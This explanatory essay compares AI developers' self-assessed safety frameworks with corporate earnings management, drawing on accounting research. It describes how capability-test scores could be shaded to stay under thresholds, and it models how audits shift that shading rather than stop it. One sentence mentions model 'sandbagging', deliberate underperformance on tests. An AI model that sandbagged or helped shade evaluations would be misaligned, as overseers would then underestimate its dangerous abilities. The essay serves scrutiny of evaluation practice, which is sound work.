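# Public safety commitments by AI developers and the pressure to manage the metrics behind them

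## Ways a company can meet a published number

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish safety commitments, many of which depend on a measurement. A developer may promise stronger safeguards once a model shows a given level of dangerous ability, or announce a safety goal and later grade itself on whether it met the goal. The company usually runs the test and interprets the result itself, so it can influence a result it has a stake in. Metric management means changing an estimate, activity, test or target to meet a published number without serving the number's purpose. The term covers unconscious bias as well as deliberate manipulation, and much of what it covers is legal.

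Publicly traded companies have faced comparable pressure over profit for far longer. Many issue earnings guidance, which are public forecasts of their own profit for a quarter or a year, and stock analysts base their estimates partly on it. Missing the number can be expensive. In the 1998 speech *The "Numbers Game"*, Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described a major company that fell one penny short and lost more than 6% of its stock value in a day.

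### Profit, accruals and a missing three cents

Profit depends partly on judgement. A company that sells on credit counts the sale before the customer pays, and some customers never pay, so the company estimates the loss in advance. It subtracts this estimate, called the allowance for doubtful accounts, from what customers owe. AccountingCoach's *Credit Risk* explains that the company also records any increase in the allowance as an expense, so a larger allowance means a lower profit now. Accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on such estimates and timing rather than on cash received or paid.

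Suppose a company has 100 million shares and has forecast a profit of $1.00 a share. Near the end of the quarter it is heading for $0.97, or $3 million short. Customers owe it $300 million, and it had planned an allowance of 5%, or $15 million, for unpaid bills. The finance chief lowers the allowance to 4%, or $12 million, which cuts the expense by $3 million without any cash moving. Ignoring tax, the company now earns exactly $1.00 a share.

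Whether anything improper has happened depends on why the finance chief chose 4%, since nobody knows yet how many customers will default. If recent payment records point to 4%, the company should use that estimate. If they point to 5%, the missing $3 million of losses will appear in a later quarter, which then starts $3 million behind and gives the finance chief a new reason to understate expected losses. Healy and Wahlen's 1999 definition of earnings management, quoted in Lisa Anderson's summary of their work, requires managers to use judgement to mislead stakeholders or to influence contracts tied to accounting numbers. Metric management is a broader concept because it doesn't require intent to mislead.

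The finance chief could also leave the allowance alone and postpone $3 million of research until the next quarter. Every figure in the accounts is then accurate, and the company still reports $1.00. Scholars call this real earnings management, which means changing the actual business to reach a profit number. An OpenStax textbook describes it as "cooking the decision and not the books". An auditor can ask for the payment records behind a 4% allowance, but has little standing to object that a laboratory should have started work in June. Managers appear to know this. When Graham et al. (2005) asked financial executives what their companies might do to meet an earnings target, 79.9% agreed that they might cut discretionary spending such as research, and 7.9% that they might alter accounting assumptions.

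Companies do use accounting adjustments to meet a published number. According to the SEC's *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (2022), the pest-control company Rollins made unsupported cuts to its reserves in one quarter of 2016 and another of 2017 that were large enough to round its earnings per share up to the next penny. Rollins paid $8 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. Because of rounding, a small adjustment can be enough. A company with 100 million shares and a profit of $99.4 million reports $0.99 a share, and another $100,000 of profit lets it report $1.00.

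### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The logic is conditional. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, which developers call a capability threshold, then the developer must add protection before going further. The industry's own case for this if-then structure, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), is that it spares developers from paying for safeguards too early and from adding them too late. (The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.)

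A typical threshold is a model's ability to significantly help someone with only basic technical training make a biological weapon. A developer needs several steps to connect this threshold to a score, beginning with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. In the least resource-intensive approach that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes, testers compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe enough to release. If the new model looks stronger, they may check whether it supplies a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon. In the most direct method, novices attempt a simulated version of the task, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

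All of this depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full capabilities. A model scores nothing on a dangerous question it refuses, even if it knows the answer, so testers use versions that refuse less. They also try better prompts, extra tools and more computing time per answer. How far to go is also a matter of judgement. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching what a realistic adversary could do with its resources and adding a safety margin, because people outside the company keep finding better techniques after a model's release. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine have capability thresholds and seven have a commitment on elicitation.

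When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add safeguards. These are tighter security around the model's weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and restrictions that stop users from accessing the dangerous ability. Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

For a profit figure, standard setters write the accounting rules, the company makes the estimates, an outside auditor checks them and the SEC can bring a case. The separation is imperfect because the company is the auditor's client, and Levitt complained that auditors felt pressure to let things pass to keep their clients. Under a safety framework, the developer does far more of the work itself. It writes the thresholds, its staff run most of the tests and its leadership decides what the results mean. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework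 and comply with it, but lets them define their own thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the staff who assess models and the staff who build them, though the same company pays both groups.

### Four ways to manage a metric

A company that is going to miss a published number can change the estimate, the activity, the target or the method of measurement. AI developers could conceivably do any of these with their safety commitments, though this does not show that any developer has.

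A company can change an estimate, as the finance chief did with the bad-debt allowance. The closest equivalent in AI testing is the buffer for future elicitation. Suppose a model scores 46 on a dangerous-capability test, and the developer treats 50 as the sign that it has crossed a threshold. The adjusted score passes 50 if the developer adds six points for techniques that people have yet to discover, but not if it adds three. A reasonable person could defend either figure, and it may take months of public use to learn which was closer to the truth.

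The postponed research is a change of activity. A developer might also give its testers two weeks when they needed six, or skip testing the version of the model that refuses less. The score then accurately records the result of a weak test. Other changes of activity are what a framework is meant to encourage. If a developer removes weapons-related material from the training data and the model is actually less dangerous as a result, the developer has met the number and served its purpose, so this is not metric management.

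A company can also move the target. In finance this means persuading analysts to lower their forecast before the results come out, so that $0.97 beats a revised $0.95. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, which they need because the science behind the thresholds is young. The same provision would let a developer change a threshold just as its model approached it. A less visible way to move the target is through the baseline for measuring risk. Some developers count only the risk that a model adds to what search engines and rival models already make possible. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this can lead to "risk creep", in which each release adds a little risk and the total keeps climbing. A baseline fixed at, say, 2023 would prevent that, but the Forum objects that a developer using one could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and that threats change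 over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

A company can keep its forecast but change the measure. OpenStax counts "unofficial earnings measures" among the techniques of income manipulation. A company that disappoints on ordinary profit can point investors to an "adjusted" profit that leaves out some awkward cost. AI developers often replace their tests, usually for the good reason that every new model scores close to 100% and the old test no longer distinguishes between them. But there may be several harder tests to choose from, and a developer could pick one that its model happens to do badly on.

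### Targets and limits

A company might look for a test its product fails because a capability threshold is a limit, a number the company wants to stay under, as a factory wants to stay under a pollution standard. A profit forecast is a target, a number the company wants to reach, and so is a safety goal on which a developer grades itself. Pressure pushes the reported figure up towards a target and down below a limit.

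An auditor of dangerous capabilities has to worry that a score is too low, whereas an auditor of profits worries mostly that the figure is too high. Overstating profit requires somebody to change an entry or a plan, but testers can understate what a model can do just by stopping early, so neglect and manipulation in testing leave much the same record. The Frontier Model Forum also raises the possibility of "sandbagging", in which the model itself deliberately underperforms.

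SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real software problems, is on the Forum's list of benchmarks for the autonomous abilities that frameworks cover. Developers also like to advertise their scores on it. A company could therefore want a high score for its launch announcement and a low one for its safety assessment, and it would have reason to use its best prompting for the announcement.

### When shading pays

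A small model, offered purely as an illustration, relates the temptation to the size of the stakes. Suppose that crossing a limit costs a company P, in delay, security spending and lost sales. Suppose also that reporting a score d points lower than the honest one costs k·d²/2. Squaring d makes each extra point harder to explain away than the one before, and k sets how steeply the difficulty rises. A company whose honest score is d points over the limit shades only if

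k·d²/2 ≤ P, which is the same as d ≤ √(2P/k).

With P = 8 and k = 1, the window is 4 points. If the limit is 50, a company with an honest score of 53 would lose 4.5 by shading its score to get under the limit and 8 by exceeding it, so it shades. At 55, shading would lose it 12.5, so it reports the true score. Across many companies, this would produce a cluster of scores just under 50 and a gap between 50 and 54, which an investigator can look for without knowing any company's honest score. With a target instead of a limit, the cluster forms just above the threshold.

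Audits raise k because a reviewer who reads the test logs or repeats some of the tests makes each point of shading riskier. Raising k from 1 to 4 halves the window to 2 points, but because of the square root, k has to reach 16 to narrow the window to 1 point.

An audit may also shift the shading elsewhere. Suppose a company can shade both the estimate and the activity, with k = 1 for each. The lowest-cost way to find 4 points is to take 2 from each, for a total cost of 4. If an auditor then begins to scrutinise estimates and k for that route rises to 4, the lowest-cost split becomes 0.8 points from the estimate and 3.2 from the activity. The total cost is 6.4, still below 8, so the company goes on shading by the full 4 points while its estimates look much cleaner to the auditor.

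Noisy measurement lowers k. If repeated runs of a test scatter by several points, a score that is 3 points too low looks like ordinary luck, and an auditor will struggle to show otherwise. A developer can even shade a score using only genuine runs. If runs vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points, a developer that runs the test five times and reports the lowest result will understate the true value by about 3.5 points on average. This can happen without anyone planning it, because testers may well look for a bug and run the test again after an alarming score, and they have less reason to after a reassuring one. The Frontier Model Forum advises multiple runs with varied prompts, which helps only if the developer decides beforehand how to combine the results.

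The formula leaves out a good deal. Some people will not shade a result whatever the incentive, and for them the window is zero. Exposure might hurt a company far more through lost reputation than through any fine, but a company known for keeping its commitments also has more to lose by admitting a miss, which raises P. P counts only the company's own losses, not the harm that an underestimated AI model could do to other people. The formula fits unconscious bias worst of all, because it assumes that somebody is weighing the consequences, and a tester who sincerely reads an ambiguous result as harmless is not. The threat of a fine would probably not change that reading, but a second measurement by someone with no stake in the answer might.

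## Earnings guidance and earnings management

If missing a profit forecast does a company serious harm, a company that publishes one should have more reason to manipulate its accounts than one that doesn't, and critics of earnings guidance have long complained that this happens. Some large companies acted on the complaint. Coca-Cola announced in 2002 that it would stop forecasting its quarterly profit and report on its long-term aims instead, and *Earnings Guidance and Managerial Myopia* (Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2005) lists AT&T, PepsiCo and Mattel among the companies that followed. In a 2003 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute, a US professional body, 75% of companies gave quarterly guidance. By 2007 the share had fallen to 27%, according to *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* (Call, Chen and colleagues, 2013).

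Companies continued to give earnings guidance. In a 2015 survey, about half of the respondents from S&P 500 companies said they gave projections of earnings per share, according to Strategic Finance's *The Trouble with Earnings Management*.

If critics of earnings guidance are right, AI developers that publish thresholds and goals may be creating similar pressure to manage their metrics. Accounting researchers can compare thousands of companies, some that issue guidance and some that don't, while nobody studying AI developers has a sample like that. Even so, the accounting results are mixed, in large part because the studies use different comparison groups.

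### Why a forecast might help or hurt

The economist Jeremy Stein gave the pessimistic view a formal basis in 1989, and *Quarterly earnings guidance and real earnings management* (García Osma, Guillamón Saorín and Mercado, 2022) summarises his argument. Managers care about today's share price, perhaps because their pay depends on it or because the company will soon need to sell new shares. Investors treat current profit as a sign of future profit, so a manager can raise the share price by increasing current profit at the expense of future profit, for instance by investing too little. Investors anticipate this and mark down every company's profit to allow for it. A manager who refuses to do this faces the same markdown, and so gains nothing by refusing. As a result, all the companies underinvest even though investors are not fooled.

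Stein's model does not include earnings guidance. The critics' complaint follows from it only if one also assumes that publishing a forecast makes managers or investors care more about the current quarter. In some later models, voluntary disclosure does have that effect.

On the optimistic view, earnings guidance reduces earnings management. A company heading for $0.97 a share when analysts expect $1.00 can tell them so in the middle of the quarter. Once they lower their forecasts to $0.97, the company has no gap to close through accounting. Dutta and Gigler, in a theoretical paper from 2002, add that a forecast helps shareholders monitor what managers later report, which makes misreporting harder. This second mechanism works only if a reported figure follows the forecast. Companies usually report quarterly profit within weeks, but when an AI developer says that a model falls short of a capability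 threshold, there may never be a later figure that could contradict it.

### Accruals

The best-known evidence for the critics is a 1999 study by Kasznik of companies that issued annual forecasts. Kasznik expected managers to push reported profit towards their own forecasts because they feared investor lawsuits and losing a reputation for accuracy. Both risks are probably greater when a forecast is too high than when it is too low, and they grow with the size of the error. The pressure should therefore be greatest on a company heading for a profit far below its forecast.

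Like most researchers in this field, Kasznik measured the result with abnormal accruals. The usual starting point is a statistical model, published by Jennifer Jones in 1991, that predicts a company's accruals from its sales growth and its plant and equipment, using the pattern at other companies. The difference between actual and predicted accruals counts as abnormal. If a company has accruals of $20 million and the model predicts $12 million, the abnormal part is $8 million. It could come from a finance chief who trimmed the bad-debt allowance, or from a large customer who ordered in the last week of the quarter and has not paid yet.

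Companies whose profit was below their own annual forecast had positive abnormal accruals, which suggests they made accounting choices that raised profit but still missed the forecast. This is reasonable evidence that managers adjust accounts to get closer to a forecast they have issued. It is much weaker evidence against issuing guidance, because a company without its own forecast can still miss some other target and may have a similar reason to adjust its accounts.

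Call and colleagues asked whether companies that issue earnings guidance manage their profit more than companies that do not. They used US data from 2001 to 2010 and counted only quarterly forecasts issued in the last 90 days of the quarter. The starting date matters because, until Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect in late 2000, companies could give forecasts privately to favoured analysts, and the databases missed these.

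Companies that issue earnings guidance tend to be larger than those that don't, and more analysts follow them. Call and colleagues therefore estimated each company's probability of issuing guidance from its size, profitability, growth prospects, analyst coverage, institutional ownership and the predictability of its profit. They then paired each company that issued guidance with the company without guidance that had the closest probability in the same quarter. They used both abnormal accruals and a similar measure limited to revenue.

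Companies that gave guidance managed their earnings less on both measures. Their abnormal accruals were 4.3% smaller than those of the matched companies, and their abnormal revenues were 6.1% smaller. For companies that had given guidance in each of the last four quarters, the gaps grew to 10.9% and 14.5%. In these figures, hiding profit for a later quarter counts the same as inflating it. When Call and colleagues separated the two, companies that gave guidance did less of both. Even those that guided analysts upwards, and so might seem to have had the highest expectations to meet, inflated profit less than companies that gave no guidance. Among companies about to need outside money, which have a particular incentive to inflate profit, guidance either made no difference or was associated with less earnings management.

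The percentages are small fractions of a very noisy quantity. The average abnormal accrual in the sample was 2.59% of assets a quarter. For a company with $1 billion of assets, that is about $26 million of accruals the model could not explain, and the 4.3% gap is about $1.1 million. A finance chief who needs three more cents a share on 100 million shares must find $3 million, which would be easy to hide within that $26 million. The gap could therefore reflect restraint by companies that guide, or it could mean that their accruals are a little easier to predict. The matching addresses the second possibility only to the extent that the databases record the relevant traits.

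Following the same company over time avoids part of this problem. Call and colleagues found 57 companies that began issuing guidance after at least two years without it and 110 that stopped after at least two years of issuing it. Abnormal accruals fell at the companies that started and rose at those that stopped. The revenue measure did not change significantly in either group. Both groups are small, and a company may well stop forecasting because its business has become harder to forecast, which would raise its abnormal accruals even without earnings management.

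Another comparison by Call and colleagues is directly relevant to Kasznik's result. In a footnote, without a table, they report that they matched companies that issued only annual forecasts with companies that issued none and found no difference on either measure. Kasznik's result can still be right if companies that issue no forecasts behave the same way when they are about to fall short of someone else's expectations.

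Acito (2011), in *Does quarterly earnings guidance increase or reduce earnings management?*, found that companies that issued earnings guidance recorded large abnormal accruals to beat their own forecast, but not to beat the analysts' forecast. Companies that did not issue guidance recorded large abnormal accruals to beat the analysts' forecast, so a company that gives up its own forecast leaves analysts to set the target. The totals were similar, and Acito found no statistical relation between guidance and the likelihood of accounting irregularities. This is a doctoral dissertation, and its accrual measure is as noisy as those in other studies. But it explains how Kasznik could find companies managing earnings towards their own forecasts while Call and colleagues found no excess of earnings management among companies that issued guidance.

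### Research budgets and full warehouses

Accruals may be the wrong place to look for earnings management. The executives whom Graham et al. surveyed were far readier to mention spending cuts than accounting changes, and also said they would postpone new investments. Some of those interviewed deplored the culture of issuing quarterly guidance and then having to meet it. These answers concern what a company might do to reach a target from any source, so they are evidence that executives are willing to manage earnings, but not that guidance makes them more willing.

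Cheng and colleagues tested whether companies that frequently give earnings guidance invest less in research. They chose research spending because US accounting rules deduct it from profit at once, while the benefits take years to arrive. They ranked 989 US companies within their industries by how many of the 12 quarters from 2001 to 2003 each had given guidance in. The top third, 309 "dedicated" guiders, gave guidance in an average of 9.7 quarters. The bottom third, 340 "occasional" guiders, averaged 1.1 quarters, and many of them never gave guidance.

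Dedicated guiders spent 4.8% of their assets a year on research, compared with 6.3% for occasional guiders. After controlling for size, growth prospects, debt, analyst coverage and other factors, the gap was 0.68% of assets, meaning dedicated guiders still spent over 10% less. Their return on assets also grew more slowly.

This is the critics' strongest evidence on real earnings management, but it has obvious weaknesses. The controls removed more than half of the gap, and better controls might have removed more. Much of the raw difference came from healthcare, where dedicated guiders spent 9% of assets on research and occasional guiders spent 24%. A gap that wide probably comes from comparing established companies with young ones that have little except research. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that short-sighted managers may choose both to guide and to cut research, in which case guidance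 does not cause the cuts. They also acknowledge that a company in trouble might sensibly reduce its research while issuing forecasts to prepare investors for bad news.

García Osma and colleagues also considered other kinds of real earnings management, including overproduction, which raises reported profit by spreading fixed costs over more units. Suppose a factory costs $10 million to run for a quarter however much it makes, and the company will sell one million units. If it makes one million, each unit carries $10 of factory cost and the whole $10 million comes off profit. If it makes 1.25 million, each carries $8, so the units sold take $8 million off profit and the remaining $2 million is recorded as part of the value of unsold goods. Profit is $2 million higher and every entry is correct, but the company owns 250,000 units that it may struggle to sell.

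Their measure adds two quantities: production cost above what a model predicts from sales, and spending on research, advertising and administration below what a model predicts. They applied it to 56,295 company-quarters from 2003 to 2017 and kept only quarters in which the total pointed to inflated profit. In a simple comparison, guiders and non-guiders had the same total, about 8.3% of assets, but guiders fell short on discretionary spending by more (5.2% of assets against 4.7%) and overproduced by less (3.0% against 3.5%). So looking only at spending, as Cheng and colleagues did, shows guiders cutting more, while adding both parts shows no difference.

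The plain comparison is still flawed because companies choose whether to guide. García Osma and colleagues dealt with this by looking for events that push companies into guidance for reasons unrelated to their own business. When brokerage firms shrink, the companies they cover lose analysts. Companies value analysts' attention and often respond by issuing forecasts. If a brokerage loses a fifth of its analysts, the method assigns each company it covers a one-in-five chance of losing its analyst there. The researchers treated an expected loss of more than 15% of a company's analysts as a shock, which for the average company in the sample meant losing about one analyst out of six.

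Companies that lost analyst coverage tended to do more real earnings management, unless they issued guidance. Among companies that lost coverage, those that issued guidance had lower total real earnings management than those that did not, by about 0.5% of assets, or roughly 6% of the average. The result held up in many checks, including a placebo test with randomly assigned shocks.

The finding covers guidance that a company issues to fill a gap in what investors know, which was about one guidance quarter in nine. The paper acknowledges that companies still chose whether to respond to such gaps. For all other guidance, the estimated link with real earnings management was close to zero. The abstract also warns about infrequent guiders, but the paper itself concludes that the data do not support the warning. The coefficient for occasional guiders is 0.116 with a standard error of 0.111, so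 it cannot be distinguished from zero.

Quinto (2020) reweighted companies that gave no guidance so that, on average, they resembled those that did. The companies that gave guidance performed better on a variety of measures over the next three and five years, with no sign of more earnings management or of underinvestment. The finding on earnings management and underinvestment is more useful, because the better performance may explain the guidance. Managers who expect several good years are probably more willing to publish forecasts.

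### Companies that stopped

If guidance holds back investment, companies that stop giving it should invest more. Houston, Lev and Tucker tested this in 2010 and found no evidence that capital spending or research rose after companies stopped. García Osma and colleagues, who report this result, point out that companies tend to stop after poor performance. Such companies may lack the money to invest more, which makes the test less decisive.

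Houston, Lev and Tucker did find that the information available to investors deteriorated after companies stopped giving guidance, mainly because analysts stopped covering them. In a 2011 study of such companies, Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal also found that disclosure got worse.

Evidence on accruals at companies that stopped issuing guidance is mixed. Call and colleagues found that abnormal accruals rose among these companies, while a 2014 study by Hu and co-authors found that companies that stopped had lower abnormal accruals. The sample period may explain some of the difference. Many companies began issuing public guidance only because Regulation Fair Disclosure had banned private guidance, and stopped soon afterwards, presumably once they had developed other ways to talk to investors. García Osma and colleagues found that these companies differed from other guiders on many of the outcomes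 that researchers study. A sample that starts in 2001 contains many of them, and their reasons for starting and stopping may have had little to do with pressure to meet an earnings target.

### Guiding the forecast down

A company can also avoid a miss by persuading analysts to expect less. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2001) examined individual analysts' forecasts of annual profit from 1983 to 1998. They tested a complaint from regulators and the business press that analysts start the year too optimistic and then lower their forecasts to a level the company can beat. They found strong support for it in the years after 1992.

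For each quarter in their sample, Cheng and colleagues compared the company's reported profit with the analysts' average forecast at the start of the quarter and with the last average forecast before the company announced its results.

| | Dedicated guiders | Occasional guiders |
|---|---|---|
| Met or beat the forecast from the start of the quarter | 50% | 53% |
| Met or beat the last forecast before the results | 86% | 75% |
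| Met or beat the last forecast, among quarters that fell short of the first | 75% | 52% |

Reported profit is the same in both comparisons, so only the forecast can have changed. Dedicated guiders fell short of the starting forecast in half of all quarters but avoided a miss against the final forecast in three-quarters of those, or about 37 of every 100 quarters. For occasional guiders the figure is about 24. That difference is enough to account for the whole gap in the middle row. Dedicated guiders avoided more misses because the forecasts were lowered, not because they earned more than analysts first expected.

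Guidance could produce many near hits without manipulation, because it helps analysts forecast more accurately. Call and colleagues found that guiders were more likely than other companies to match the analysts' forecast exactly, to beat it by a cent or two and to miss it by a cent or two. Manipulation alone would not produce the extra near misses, and accuracy alone would not produce an 86% success rate, since a more accurate analyst should still err in both directions.

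García Osma and colleagues also found that, except in quarters when a company had just lost analysts, analysts' forecasts in the days before the company issued guidance were closer to the eventual profit than the guidance was. Managers know more about their own quarter than any analyst does, so it is odd that their forecasts were worse, unless some of them were aiming at something other than accuracy.

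Whether a lowered forecast counts as metric management depends on whether the managers believed it. Suppose analysts expect earnings of $1.03 per share, the company's own staff expect $1.00, and the company issues guidance of $0.98. It then reports $1.00 and beats its guidance by two cents. The accounts are accurate, the research budget is intact, and a study of accruals or spending would find no sign of manipulation. Guidance of $1.00 would have served its purpose by telling investors what the company expected.

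Beating a forecast is therefore poor evidence of manipulation in this debate. A researcher who counted narrow beats would conclude that companies that give guidance manage their profit more, when many of them had only managed the forecast. This also fits Acito's results, in which companies that gave guidance clustered more heavily just past the analysts' forecast than companies that did not, yet showed no large abnormal accruals for getting past it. An AI developer that grades itself on its own safety goals can similarly announce goals that its staff already expect to reach, and an audit would find the grades correct.

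### Following the profit into the next period

A second weakness of using clusters of results just past a threshold as evidence is that companies just short of the threshold often look equally suspicious. In 2003 Dechow, Richardson and Tuna compared companies that reported small profits with companies that reported small losses. Both groups had high abnormal accruals compared with companies in general, and a similar proportion of each group had accruals that raised profit. Some companies may have shaded their results to report a profit, but accruals did not distinguish the companies with small profits from those with small losses.

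In 2013 Ray Ball, an accounting professor, went further and disputed the belief that earnings management is widespread, arguing that the amounts studies attribute to it are implausibly large. Auditors can see the books and have good reason to look for distortions, yet they apparently don't find them, while academics claim to detect them from published figures. The accrual numbers partly support him. The average abnormal accrual in the sample of Call and colleagues equals 10% of a company's assets, and it is hard to believe that the average company distorts its accounts by that much every year.

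Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, respond to the objection with a different approach. Managed profit has to reverse. A company that understates its bad debts takes a loss the next year that shows up in accruals, while one that cuts its advertising loses sales the next year, which shows up mostly in cash. So one can test whether the profit of suspected companies fades faster than that of similar companies, then check whether the fading is in accruals or cash.

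They applied this to fourth quarters, with data from 1984 to 2022. The suspects were companies that had matched the analysts' forecast or beaten it by one cent, and the comparison group had missed by one or two cents. For each extra dollar of current profit, the suspects' profit in the next period fell by about nine cents more than the comparison group's. The whole difference came through accruals, with no significant change in cash. When they fitted a model that included both kinds of management, the best fit put 99.9% of the adjustment in accruals. Their explanation is that a company has little time to change its operations in the last few weeks of a quarter, whereas it makes its accounting estimates after most of the business is done.

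This fits poorly with the survey, in which executives were much more willing to mention spending cuts than accounting changes. People may find it easier to admit to postponing an advertising campaign than to skewing an estimate. The time periods also differ, and a manager who sees trouble coming in the spring has time to cut a budget. When Gerakos and colleagues looked at whole years, and at companies whose profit had risen slightly without sales growth, they found signs of both methods.

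This approach has its own assumptions, namely that accrual adjustments reverse fully in the next period and that companies one cent above a forecast would otherwise resemble companies one cent below it. The study also did not test guidance, and some of the forecasts in its sample will have followed a company's own guidance while others will not. It does provide evidence of shading around a watched number without relying on the usual abnormal-accrual models, and the researchers consider the size of the effect plausible.

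### Numbers that no company issued

Companies can manage earnings towards benchmarks other than their own guidance, including some that are not forecasts at all. Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (2006) found signs in cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending that companies with profits just above zero had changed their operations to avoid reporting a loss. In the annual test by Gerakos and colleagues, the companies suspected of managing earnings had just exceeded the previous year's profit. The companies in Acito's study that issued no guidance were shading their results towards analysts' forecasts.

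The evidence supports a broader claim than the critics made, that managers adjust reported earnings towards whichever number investors are watching, no matter who issued it. When a company publishes its own forecast, it seems to redirect this effort, and nobody has shown convincingly that the total increases. The better-matched comparisons even suggest that quarterly guidance slightly reduces earnings management, though the measures are noisy enough that a sceptic could reasonably doubt this. An AI developer that withdrew its published thresholds would probably still feel pressure from scores that customers and rivals follow, and outsiders would find it harder to know which number to check.

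Individual companies can still behave badly despite these averages, as the pest-control company Rollins did when it cut its reserves to gain a penny a share. Call and colleagues also warn that they cannot predict from their result what would happen if regulators made guidance compulsory, because every company in their guiding group had volunteered. Managers who expect a forecast to embarrass them can decline to make one. Large AI developers in California can no longer opt out of safety frameworks, although they still write their own thresholds.

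## Accounting reform after Sarbanes-Oxley

Companies whose shares trade in the US can choose whether to forecast their profit, but they must comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed the law in July 2002, after a run of accounting scandals, to make published profits more trustworthy. After two decades of study, researchers have not settled whether companies then managed their profit less or only managed it by other means.

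The scandals began in October 2001, when the energy company Enron announced a $1 billion charge for accounting errors. Enron went bankrupt, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also collapsed. The telecoms company WorldCom, which had committed a cruder fraud, then filed for a larger bankruptcy.

### What the law changed

Sarbanes-Oxley requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts personally, and those who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The law also covers internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's records accurate, such as a rule that the salesperson who books a sale can't also approve the customer's credit. Management must report every year on whether these controls work, and at larger companies the outside auditor tests them too. An auditor who finds a serious gap issues an adverse opinion, which investors can read.

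Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors review selected audits in depth and examine each firm's system of quality control, according to CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts. The same regime applies to foreign firms that audit any company listed on a US exchange.

Enforcement grew at the same time. *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* (Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2007) reports that the SEC issued 125 accounting and auditing enforcement releases in 2001, 209 in 2002, 237 in 2003 and 209 in 2004.

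Sarbanes-Oxley makes it riskier to bias an accounting estimate, because the finance chief has to sign for it and an inspector may question the auditor who accepts it. Executives who postpone research to raise earnings don't face these risks.

### Why tighter rules might shift earnings management

Accounting rules govern how a company records a transaction, but they cannot distinguish an ordinary transaction from one that managers arranged to influence reported earnings. For this reason, *Earnings Management, Conservatism, and Earnings Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2011) concludes that standards often cannot prevent real earnings management. Ewert and Wagenhofer also do not favour simply abolishing judgement in accounting. A rule against estimating future losses would stop managers from biasing the estimate, but investors could no longer learn from the accounts what losses managers expect.

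Amy Zang tested whether companies switch between manipulating accruals and changing real activity, such as cutting advertising or research, when one method becomes harder to use. She used 6,680 company-years from 1987 to 2008 in which a company had narrowly reached the previous year's profit, zero profit or the analysts' forecast. According to a summary by her university, HKUST (2013), companies relied more on real activity when closer regulatory scrutiny (including Sarbanes-Oxley), accrual manipulation in earlier years or a short operating cycle left them little room in their accounts. Companies with short operating cycles collect their cash quickly and so have less to estimate. Companies relied more on accruals when they were weak competitors or in poor financial health, presumably because cutting advertising or research would hurt them most.

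Zang also used the fact that managers have to cut spending before the year ends but can still adjust estimates afterwards. Suppose a finance chief needs $3 million and expects to save all of it by postponing research, but saves only $2 million. The missing $1 million can still come from the bad-debt allowance, and an auditor who examined only the estimates would see just that third of the adjustment. Zang found that accruals contributed more when real activity contributed less than expected, and less when it contributed more.

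Ewert and Wagenhofer had proposed another mechanism in 2005, in a model of tighter accounting standards. Tighter standards make reported profit more reliable, so investors react to it more strongly, which increases the reward for raising profit by cutting research. A stripped-down version shows the logic. Suppose that each extra dollar of reported profit adds b dollars to the company's market value, and that raising profit by r through real cuts costs the company c·r²/2. The manager gains most at

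r = b/c.

With amounts in millions of dollars, b = 10 and c = 5 give r = 2. If better accounting raises b to 12, r rises to 2.4. In this version, managers cut more research because the cuts now bring a larger benefit, even if none of them had ever manipulated accruals.

### Accruals fell, but the rise in real activity is disputed

The best-known test is *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007), which covers 87,217 company-years from 8,157 US companies between 1987 and 2005. Abnormal accruals grew over the years to 2001, were especially large in 2000 and 2001, and fell after the law passed. Most of the fall was in accruals that raise profit. To check the measure, Cohen, Dey and Lys looked up the companies involved in the scandals and found that all but one were in the top tenth for abnormal accruals.

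Real earnings management increased after 2002, while accrual-based earnings management declined. Companies' production costs rose above the levels expected from their sales, and their spending on research, advertising and administration fell below them. Companies that had narrowly reached a benchmark showed the same switch, with smaller profit-raising accruals and more signs of real earnings management than similar companies before the law.

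The accrual half of this finding is more convincing. In both periods, companies that had narrowly reached a benchmark showed less real earnings management than other companies, which is odd if the measure captures what companies do to reach benchmarks. The combined index of real activity is also hard to interpret. As the 2007 draft describes it, the index adds up abnormal cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending, so overproduction raises it and a cut in research lowers it, though both raise reported earnings.

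Cohen and colleagues do not credit the law alone for the change, and they say their analysis cannot show whether total earnings management fell. One complication is that stock options rose to as much as 45% of executives' pay in 2001. Once the researchers controlled for pay, accruals in the scandal years no longer stood out from the trend. Thomas Lys, one of the three researchers, told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that the law had been necessary because "people were really cooking the books", but he also asked whether the cure was worse than the disease.

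Later work has weakened the result. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, reran the analysis and extended it beyond 2005. They confirmed many of the conclusions, but found that the decline in accrual earnings management and the increase in real earnings management both depended on some research design choices. The link between doing less of one and more of the other was also weaker after the law than before it.

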